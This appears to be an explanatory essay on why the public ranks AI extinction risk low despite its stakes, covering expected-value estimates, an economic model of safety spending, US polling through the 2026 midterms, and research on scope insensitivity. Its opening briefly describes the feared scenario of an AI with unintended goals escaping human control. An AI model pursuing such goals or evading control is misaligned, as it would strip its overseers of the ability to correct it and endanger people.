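# Why catastrophic AI risk draws less concern than its stakes suggest, and whether that matters

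## What would a proportionate response to AI extinction risk be?

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence kills all humans. Catastrophic AI risk also includes disasters that kill very many people or permanently end human control. Many people tell pollsters they take these dangers seriously, but far fewer rank them among their main worries, and fewer still act on them. Some writers attribute this gap to a failure of human psychology, while others think the public has sensibly discounted a speculative claim.

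People who warn of extinction argue that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at most tasks, and that nobody has a dependable way to make such systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A system with other goals might escape human control, perhaps permanently. Another worry is misuse, such as someone using an AI to design a virus. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). That week the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Christiano warned of losing control of AI, which is easy to confuse with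 the deaths Coxon warned about.

### Where the complaint comes from

The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the complaint in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). The Spanish flu killed 25 to 50 million people and the Second World War 60 million. Yudkowsky wrote that much larger numbers of deaths, and above all the extinction of the species, seemed to trigger a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. Most of the chapter reviews biases that psychologists had documented in the laboratory, but he offered this observation as an anecdote. He added that nobody had yet done experiments on how people think about existential risks (roughly, risks of extinction or of a collapse with no recovery).

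In a 2016 TED talk, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris criticized how people feel about AI risk rather than how they reason about it. He said that "we seem unable to marshal an appropriate emotional response" to the danger, and admitted that he shared this inability. An audience told that its grandchildren would probably starve in a global famine would not find the news interesting, Harris said, but "death by science fiction" is "fun". Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he also said that people would feel more urgency if aliens sent word that they would arrive in 50 years than they feel about AI.

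### Belief, feeling, priority and action

That admission is more useful than the charge because it separates things that the complaint treats as one. Harris believed in the danger, did not feel it, and acted anyway. Belief is the probability a person assigns to the danger, and feeling is the fear or dread that goes with it. Priority, which political scientists call salience, is how high the issue ranks against everything else the person cares about. Action is what the person does, such as a vote, a donation, a change of career, or a law. Polls mostly record stated concern, the worry a person reports when a pollster asks about a danger by name. Stated concern mixes belief with feeling and reveals little about priority, since the pollster has already brought the subject up.

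Belief in a risk, fear of it and action against it do not always go together. A homeowner can buy fire insurance without worrying much about fires, and a nervous flyer can know that the plane is safe. Inside the AI industry, belief in the risk, and perhaps fear of it, coexist with a race to build the technology. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in an interview with Gilson (2026), described the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice makes all of them worse off. Each laboratory reasons that the others will continue whatever it does, so slowing down alone achieves nothing. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. It is not obvious that more fear would change the behaviour of people in that position.

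Most explanations of the public's muted response concern a link between two of these four. Scope insensitivity is the tendency for concern, or willingness to pay, to change little when the number of victims changes greatly. Psychological distance is how remote something seems in time, place, social closeness or likelihood. Either could leave someone who accepts the warnings unconcerned. Fatalism, the belief that an outcome will happen whatever one does, or low efficacy could keep a frightened person from acting. Efficacy is the belief that an action would work (response efficacy), that one can take it oneself (self-efficacy), or that a group can succeed together (collective efficacy).

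Harris's charge is about emotional calibration, the degree to which the strength of a feeling matches the probability and size of the danger it is about. Whether feelings should match dangers in this way is debatable. Campaigners who use fear appeals, messages that describe a threat to frighten people into a recommended action, assume that people aren't acting because they don't feel enough fear. If the public did become frightened, the effect on law would depend on policy responsiveness, the degree to which government decisions follow public opinion.

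Calling a response too small, though, requires some idea of the right size. That can be judged by the number of expected deaths, by how much spending would be justified, or by how society treats comparable dangers.

### Expected deaths

An expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing about 8 billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, more than the Second World War killed. If the 1% is spread over a decade, that is 8 million a year. This calculation lets us compare rare disasters with common ones, but it is not a forecast, since in 99 cases out of 100 nobody dies.

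The result is proportional to the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. At 0.001%, the same calculation gives 80,000 expected deaths, comparable to many problems that societies handle without alarm. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that no event has ever killed 5 billion people, so we can't estimate the frequency of such events from past cases. They rely instead on published judgements, and researchers' judgements about AI differ widely.

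If expected-value reasoning counts only people now alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, so the common objection that it lets minuscule probabilities of enormous harms dictate everything doesn't really apply. The objection is stronger when future people are counted too. If extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives, the same one-in-a-billion chance is equivalent to a million deaths, and almost any sacrifice today looks worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley call this overshooting. A government that took the argument literally would impose extreme burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and they would vote it out.

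Schubert (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, describes experiments with Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber on how much weight ordinary people give to those future lives. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. A large majority thought the step from no deaths to 80% was worse than the step from 80% to 100%. More participants judged the second step worse when reminded that humanity could recover from the smaller disaster, and a clear majority did when told to expect an extraordinarily long and good future. Someone who treats extinction as only somewhat worse than a terrible war is therefore not making an arithmetical mistake, and may be counting only the people alive today. Even that count gives 80 million expected deaths at a 1% risk.

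### What would be worth spending?

Governments routinely put a price on small chances of death. US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of one death is worth $100,000. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) applied this method to AI. US output per person is about $85,000 a year, so removing a 1% risk of death for everyone would be worth more than a year of GDP.

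The model has one representative person, who takes the development of AI as given and divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period of some years, extinction either happens or doesn't. Spending makes it less likely but leaves less to consume. At the best division, the last dollar of consumption given up buys a dollar's worth of survival, and that condition rearranges into a short formula:

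s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the effectiveness of spending (the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%), δ is the probability of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with numbers meant to be low: an η of 0.01, a δ of 1%, and a v of about 180, which is a $10 million value of life divided by annual consumption of $56,000. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or roughly 1.8% of GDP, with no value placed on future generations.

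The full version replaces the fixed η with a curve. The baseline case assumes that the risk starts at 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, and that the danger arrives after ten years. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best spending level falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if the calculation also counts one future generation the size of the present population. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the uncertain parameters drawn at random. The average best spending level was 8.1% of GDP, and in about 65% of runs it was at least 1%, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year.

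These percentages look too high on the paper's own terms, at least in the March 2025 version. Jones puts the willingness to pay for removing the *entire* 1% risk at 1.2 years of GDP, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and removes only a third of the risk. The likely cause is that the model counts only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten. If all ten years are counted, the spending is not worthwhile in the baseline case, because a year of GDP, or $85,000 per person, would cut each person's chance of dying by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. At a starting risk of 5%, the benefit of the same spending would be worth $125,000, which exceeds the cost. The 1.8% from the simple formula is also safer to read as a total for the decade, or about $56 billion a year in the United States, which is far below 15.8% of GDP.

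Even in the model as published, the best amount to spend is zero if the starting risk is 0.1%, or if money works a fifth as well as in the baseline. It was also zero in a third of the simulations. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether spending would lower the risk, and the inputs for that are guesses. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1%. But they compare a risky future with one in which payment makes safety certain, and no such guarantee is available.

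Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models one way that spending on safety could reduce the risk. A laboratory shifts computing power from its customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder scenario. Those reductions depend on an assumed rate at which research produces safety knowledge, which nobody has observed. Gan also notes that legitimate safety research can make AI more capable, which works against the purpose. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects to an earlier step in the argument. It argues that work such as Jones's assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm humans and never examines what incentives it would have to help them.

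### Pandemics and nuclear war

One can judge what response would be proportionate without putting a value on lives, by looking at how societies treat similar dangers. Many leading AI researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Pandemics are the most favorable precedent for large spending. Jones relies on the example of Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% and led the United States to give up nearly 4% of GDP. But people made that sacrifice while hospitals were filling, and Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Spending in advance of a pandemic is a fairer comparison for AI, and it is much smaller. The White House requested $88.2 billion over five years in its 2023 budget to prepare for biological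 threats.

For nuclear war, the relevant figure is the cost of making it less likely. Shulman and Thornley estimate that their list of measures to do this would cost no more than $10 billion over a decade. A campaign group estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent a record $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025 (ExchangeMonitor, *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025*, 2026), but that money maintains and modernises arsenals.

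*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants were $65 million in 2025, so this funder already puts AI ahead of pandemics. Governments' budgets would suggest the opposite order. Shulman and Thornley argue that spending on pandemics is itself too low, so matching either the funder's or governments' level would not show that spending on AI is proportionate. They estimate that a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion. If it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $646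 billion even at a low value per life and a steep discount for the delay.

AI accounts for up to $10 billion of that package over the whole decade. At Jones's 1% of GDP a year, that sum would be spent in under two weeks. The figures differ partly because Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of research and governance work that a government could start funding now, while Jones asks what survival would be worth if money could keep on buying it. A single philanthropy's commitments for 2026 already match the annual rate of the smaller figure, but they cover only about a third of one percent of Jones's.

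## How worried are people, and how high do they rank the danger?

The polling firm YouGov has been asking Americans about AI and extinction since spring 2023. On April 3 of that year, it asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov 2023). Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. Another 23% were not very concerned, 17% were not concerned at all, and 13% were unsure.

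Earlier questions in the survey may have inflated this result. Respondents had just answered one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and another about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore polled another 1,000 adult citizens on April 7–11. It explains that it dropped the intelligence question, moved the pause question later, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity (10% did). The result was 46% again, so the earlier questions had probably not inflated it much.

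AI came fifth on the list of nine. Nuclear weapons and a world war ranked highest, with 66% of respondents at least somewhat concerned that each could end humanity. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI, while an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a worldwide inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%) ranked below it. Sixty percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. Concern was also more common among people who often used AI tools (63%) than among those who never did (37%). Unfamiliarity with AI therefore doesn't seem to explain the concern, though young people may account for much of both differences.

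The national figure then dipped and recovered. YouGov (2023) found 43% of 1,989 adults concerned in November 2023. A year later, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36% of 1,110 adults. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% of 1,112 adult citizens in June. YouGov (2026) found 45% of 1,099 adult citizens concerned between March 31 and April 2, 2026. The margin of error in these smaller surveys is about four points, so the rise from 43% to 45% may be sampling error, but the rise from 36% to 45% is too large for that.

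After three years of very fast progress in AI, stated concern about extinction was back where it started. Gallup (2026) found the same dip with a different question. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned, and 52% said more concerned, up from 50% a year earlier.

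People who call themselves concerned aren't necessarily afraid. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, respondents could pick any words that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". More respondents were *very* concerned about misleading fake video and audio (63%), privacy (54%) and jobs (45%) than about the end of the human race (18%). Fifty-seven percent were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making. This is close to the loss of control that many researchers fear, although respondents may have had in mind something much more ordinary, like a computer turning down a loan.

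Although the national figure held steady, concern rose among liberals. In 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Party also made little difference in 2023. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported another YouGov survey, from August of that year, in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

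It isn't clear why liberals moved. Party loyalty may not be the reason, because neither party seems to have given its supporters much guidance on AI policy. In July 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on the issue. The political split also doesn't extend to every kind of worry about AI. Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies, found that politics had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, measured across 16 worries. Demographics of all kinds explained only 8% of the variation between people.

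### Believing it likely and ranking it low

Between May 29 and June 3, 2026, *The Argument*, an American online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters nationwide how likely AI was to cause human extinction and which issues mattered most to them (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Twenty-seven percent thought extinction from AI was likely, and six percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

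Voters who think AI will probably cause human extinction are hardly more likely than other voters to rank it among their top two issues. If 27% of voters think extinction likely, and 25% think so without ranking AI in their top two, only about 2% do both. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction, compared with about one in eighteen (4 in 73) of everyone else. Rounding could change both fractions quite a bit, but it couldn't create a wide gap between them.

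A "top issue" question measures what people want politicians to deal with now, so it goes too far to say that people who don't choose AI "don't care" about its dangers. Someone can care a great deal and still rank AI third, behind rent and a war. Others may think extinction is likely, but only in some distant century, or doubt that Congress could do anything about it.

Jain, who runs political polling for *The Argument*, thinks the danger stays theoretical as long as voters don't see AI affecting their own lives. His evidence is that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the industries already most exposed to AI. He compares AI with abortion, arguing that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular in polls for years, but the polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs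 worries that only a crisis would make AI salient. The abortion comparison offers limited reassurance, because voters can respond to an unpopular ruling at the next election but not to a catastrophe that kills everyone.

A second survey that June put AI even lower. Echelon Insights (2026) gave voters a list of 16 issues and asked them to pick the biggest one facing the country, then the second biggest. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, for a combined 4%, the same as taxes and drug abuse. The combined figure was 46% for the cost of living, 29% for political corruption and 14% for immigration. The environment and climate change, an issue with decades of campaigning behind it, got 6%. AI might well have done worse if voters had been free to name any issue instead of choosing from a list that included it.

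### September 2026

The warnings that brought extinction into the news came from inside the industry, beginning with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within ten years at above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk.

About two-thirds of Americans surveyed saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a Turkish news agency report carried by The Express Tribune. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* gives a figure of 63% from a Public First poll for Politico on the odds that AI would lead to extinction. The two reports probably describe the same survey. Respondents could take "moderate"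 to mean a one-in-three chance or one in a thousand.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow development but not stop it, and they were optimistic about AI's contribution to science. The same warnings prompted a British survey, which YouGov published as *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. In the United States, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a September 18–21 poll for *The Economist*.

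Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reported the highest and most recent figure: 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, 38% of them very concerned. That AI "could potentially threaten" survival is a much weaker claim than that it *will* cause the end of the human race, the wording behind YouGov's 45% in April, so the 28-point difference doesn't show that worry jumped in six months. About three-quarters of voters had already agreed in August 2023 that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence, and on that comparison public opinion had barely moved in three years.

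Concern probably did rise in September, since YouGov found it increasing in both countries, but the size of the rise is less certain. If liberals make up about a quarter of American adults, the 19-point increase among them since 2023 would raise the national figure by about five points, which would matter but is much less dramatic than the 73% figure suggests.

Quinnipiac's other results suggest that the warnings changed some opinions but not others. Fifty-three percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had found 55% in March, up from 44% in April 2025. Coxon's warning had reached a public more worried about misuse than about AI acting on its own, since 52%, when asked to choose, were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Eighty-six percent supported independent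 safety standards for AI companies even if development slowed.

### The midterm elections

American voters chose a new Congress on November 3, 2026, about seven weeks after the warnings. In July, voters had most wanted candidates to talk about economic issues, by a wide margin (Pew Research Center, 2026). The economy was still the top issue in October, according to *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), and clear majorities in both parties also said the future of democracy was very important to their vote. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Associated Press, 2026) found that voters across the parties shared those two priorities, costs and Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the leading issues.

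AI also came well behind the economy and living costs in a direct comparison, a survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). On election day, in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered roughly 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves perhaps 30% for every other issue, including immigration, healthcare and AI.

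So September didn't make AI a leading issue. It may have raised AI from the 4% or 6% of early summer to about 10%, a large proportional increase that would still leave it far from the top. These surveys can't show whether September's worry lasted, because they measured priorities, and worry can persist or fade without changing them.

The physical, local side of AI did become an election issue, and candidates had to answer for data centers. Seventy-two percent of people in a poll cited by EconoTimes opposed an AI data center in their own community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed them. In Ohio, where data centers were a campaign issue, opponents of local construction voted for the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won the Senate seat, according to *See CBS News exit poll results for the 2026 midterm elections*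 (De Pinto and Backus, 2026). Brown also led among voters who rated the economy badly, so data centers may not have decided the race. People can also oppose a nearby data center because of electricity bills or noise, without thinking about extinction.

### Why the numbers differ so much

By choosing the right survey, a writer can report that three-quarters of Americans take the danger seriously or that almost none do.

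| What respondents said | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | August 2023 | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | March–April 2026 | 45% |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | May–June 2026 | 27% |
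| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | August 2025 | 16% |
| AI is among their two top issues | May–June 2026 | 6% |
| AI is the biggest issue facing the country | June 2026 | 1% |

These answers are mostly consistent. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can sensibly say that it could happen, that it is unlikely, and that they are concerned about it, because even a small chance of so large a danger can justify concern. People can also think a danger likely without being concerned about it. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Presumably some of those who thought it likely but weren't concerned trust God's judgement or think nothing can be done.

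Part of the difference comes from how the question is asked. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, a bias researchers call acquiescence. It is also easy to agree that AI *could* pose a threat, since practically anything could. A quarter of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that aliens would end the human race, which gives a rough idea of how readily people give such answers. When YouGov (2025) instead asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of extinction, aliens got 2%. AI got 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Subtracting the aliens' 25% from AI's 46% wouldn't show how much concern about AI is sincere, because the same people needn't be giving both answers. But AI's figure fell proportionally much less than aliens' when people had to choose,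 which suggests that concern about AI was more substantial.

Naming a cause also raises concern by itself. Early in the April 2023 survey, before any particular danger had been mentioned, 43% of respondents were concerned about the human race ending. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. It is inconsistent to worry more about one cause of extinction than about extinction from any cause. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it, although the question asked about concern, not probability. Similarly, only 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, even though nuclear weapons are a technology. A vivid example gives people something specific to be concerned about, and every poll on AI extinction includes one.

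The answer options matter too. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 18% of respondents chose "not sure", whereas Quinnipiac's concerned and unconcerned answers add up to 98%. If Quinnipiac's format led undecided people to pick a side, and many of them picked "somewhat concerned", that alone would account for several points of the difference. The wording of a question sometimes makes little difference, however. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the argument from worried technology leaders, and 60% with critics' arguments included as well.

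Many respondents also make up their answers on the spot. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people don't have ready-made opinions and answer survey questions from whatever comes to mind, which may be last night's news or the previous question. This probably applies to AI extinction, as 40% of Americans told YouGov in August 2025 that they understood AI issues not very much or not at all. On Zaller's account, a month of alarming headlines would raise the level of worry in polls even if hardly anyone had changed a settled view, and it would fall again once the headlines stopped. The age gap is some evidence that the answers aren't just noise, since random answers wouldn't make the young twice as worried as the old.

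Asking people for a number doesn't solve the problem, because the median can misrepresent what they think. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has surveyed Americans on how likely they think extinction from AI is. The most common answer was close to zero, but the median (the middle answer when all the answers are in order) was well above that. Suppose 35 people in a hundred say 0% or 1%, and the other 65 give answers scattered from 5% to 95%. The median might be 15%, even though hardly anybody said 15% and the largest group in agreement thinks there is practically no risk. A headline saying "the public puts the risk at 15%" would therefore be misleading.

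High answers can also mislead, because people often say 50% when they mean they have no idea, as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999). A few such answers will raise an average and can raise a median. The whole spread of answers is therefore a better guide to how many people really expect a catastrophe, and perhaps the best guide is what people pick when they have to give up another option to pick it.

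### Is there a finite pool of worry?

One explanation for AI's low rank is the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which is that people have a limited capacity for worrying, so when they worry more about one thing they worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She cited evidence that when farmers in Argentina grew more worried about the climate, they worried less about politics, although the political risks hadn't changed. If the hypothesis is right, concern about grocery prices and the Iran war may have made Americans worry less about AI.

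Covid-19 tested the hypothesis on a much larger scale, and the evidence went against it. Darrick Evensen, Lorraine Whitmarsh, Phil Bartie and colleagues, in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), surveyed the same British people before the pandemic and during its first months. Concern about the climate should have collapsed if worry were finite, but it didn't. Matthew Sisco, Sara Constantino, Yu Gao and colleagues, including Weber, studied surveys and Twitter posts in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023). People talked less about climate change as they talked more about Covid, but those who became more worried about Covid did not become less worried about the climate. The limit therefore seems to be on attention rather than worry.

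The AI polls seem to fit a growing supply of worry better than a fixed one. In YouGov's second 2023 survey, one in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, including aliens, and 17% about none. In Saad's poll, Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, although a fixed supply of worry should have forced them to care less about something. The polls aren't a clean test, however, because some people are more anxious than others, and the hypothesis is about what happens within one person when a new worry arrives. A farmer who worries about everything could still worry less about one thing after a new concern arises.

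Ranking questions, by contrast, limit how many issues people can choose, however many worry them. In the August 2025 survey on causes of extinction, which allowed three choices, only 12% of Democrats chose AI, against 18% of Republicans, even though liberals were the ones growing more worried about AI. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, against 12% of Republicans, and 35% chose a pandemic, against 19%. AI therefore had more competition for Democrats' three choices, regardless of how they felt about it.

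The same thing can happen with "top issues". A voter could become much more frightened of AI and still put prices and healthcare first, so more fear of AI wouldn't automatically raise its rank. And if the war ended and groceries got cheaper, AI could move up the list without anyone becoming more worried about it.

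## Does it matter to people how many lives are at stake?

Pollsters ask people whether AI worries them, but not whether they would worry less if it threatened one city instead of everyone. If people would worry about as much either way, their insensitivity to the number of deaths could explain much of the gap between the stakes and the response. Economists and psychologists have tested for this kind of scope insensitivity for decades, but rarely with a danger that threatened the respondents themselves.

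### Birds and refugees

In the best-known test, *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Georgia malls what they would pay for nets to keep migrating waterfowl out of ponds of waste oil. Economists were then arguing over whether surveys could put a price on environmental damage, and Exxon, which faced enormous claims over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, paid for this test of the method. Some shoppers read that the ponds killed 2,000 birds a year, some read 20,000 and some 200,000. On average they offered $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so a hundredfold increase in deaths raised the offer by a tenth.

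These answers don't necessarily show that people ignore the number of deaths. The questionnaires also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so a respondent who cared more about the species than about individual birds would have seen three small losses. A proportional offer for 100 times as many deaths would also have risen from $80 to $8,000, which few households would spend on nets.

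Most surveys of this kind find that people will pay more for a larger benefit. The economist Richard Carson's review, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), found a detectable difference in a large majority of tests. Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train later objected that a detectable difference can still be far too small. They favored a stricter test, in which the amount people would pay for a whole package should equal the sum of what they would pay for each part as it is added. Whitehead (2024) accuses the three of distorting the research and defends most of what they call his mistakes as standard practice. Complete indifference to scope, as in the bird study, is unusual, but economists still dispute whether people respond enough.

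The classic experiments on human lives varied how many people were at risk while keeping the number saved the same. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) asked 162 students whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugees who were dying of a waterborne disease. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. For camps of 11,000 people, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 on a scale from 0 to 8 and chose to send the plane 93% of the time. For camps of 250,000, the rating fell to 4.54 and they sent it 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

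The same researchers asked 165 students to imagine running a foundation and to say how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds required more lives saved when the disease killed more people. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median was 100 lives. But when the students saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, most preferred the one that saved the most people, and about 16% chose by the proportion saved.

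The format can even reverse the result. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the refugee experiments with 4,799 people in all. They reproduced the water-plane result in both attempts. The other, earlier experiment had asked students to compare each refugee program with an unrelated transport or jobs program. In all three attempts to repeat it, the result reversed, and people favored the larger camp.

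Even where the effect is well supported, it may not make people undervalue preventing extinction. The camp experiments held the number of lives saved constant and varied how many other people were in danger, and the students responded to the proportion saved. Bartels (2006) describes related research in which both the proportion and the absolute number influenced people's choices. Preventing extinction saves 100% of the people at risk, so anyone who judges by proportions should find it unusually attractive. But a policy that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9% might be harder to sell, because it can seem to barely reduce an enormous problem.

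### A curve that flattens

The usual explanation comes from research on the senses. A candle is obvious in a dark room and almost invisible at noon, because people notice a change only when it is large relative to what is already there. In the 19th century, Gustav Fechner proposed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues argue that people respond to deaths in a similar way, which they call psychophysical numbing. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people decide under uncertainty, has a value curve with the same shape, steep at first and then flatter. *Compassion Fade* explains that a gain of two therefore tends to feel less than twice as good as a gain of one.

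Suppose feeling follows the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths:

feeling = log₁₀(deaths)

A disaster that kills 1,000 people scores 3, one that kills a million scores 6, and one that kills all 8 billion scores 9.9. Extinction kills eight million times as many people as the first disaster but produces only 3.3 times the feeling. That ratio shouldn't be taken too literally, since a single death scores zero on this formula. Every tenfold increase in deaths adds one point, so going from 800 million deaths to 8 billion adds no more feeling than going from one death to ten.

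A logarithm is a rather extreme choice of curve. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study of how people perceive the death tolls of wars, in which perceived size grew with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. They say a war with nine times the deaths would seem about three times as large, but nine to the power 0.32 is about two. With this exponent, extinction would feel about 160 times as bad as the disaster that kills 1,000, compared with 3.3 times under a logarithm. The numbing also nearly disappeared when people saw the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war. The exponent rose to 0.99, which makes perceived size almost proportional to deaths and is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what people can feel.

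Both curves also keep rising. Numbing alone would make people care less about extinction than the numbers warrant, but they would still care about it more than about any smaller disaster that was equally likely. It could push extinction below ordinary problems only if the probability of extinction were also low. If people's feelings follow the 0.32 curve and they multiply the feeling by the chance that the disaster happens, a 1% chance of extinction feels about as bad as 4,500 certain deaths, roughly as many as die on American roads in six weeks. Without the flattening, it would feel as bad as 80 million, because the curve shrinks the stakes while the low probability still counts in full. People may not weigh probability this carefully, though, particularly when they are frightened.

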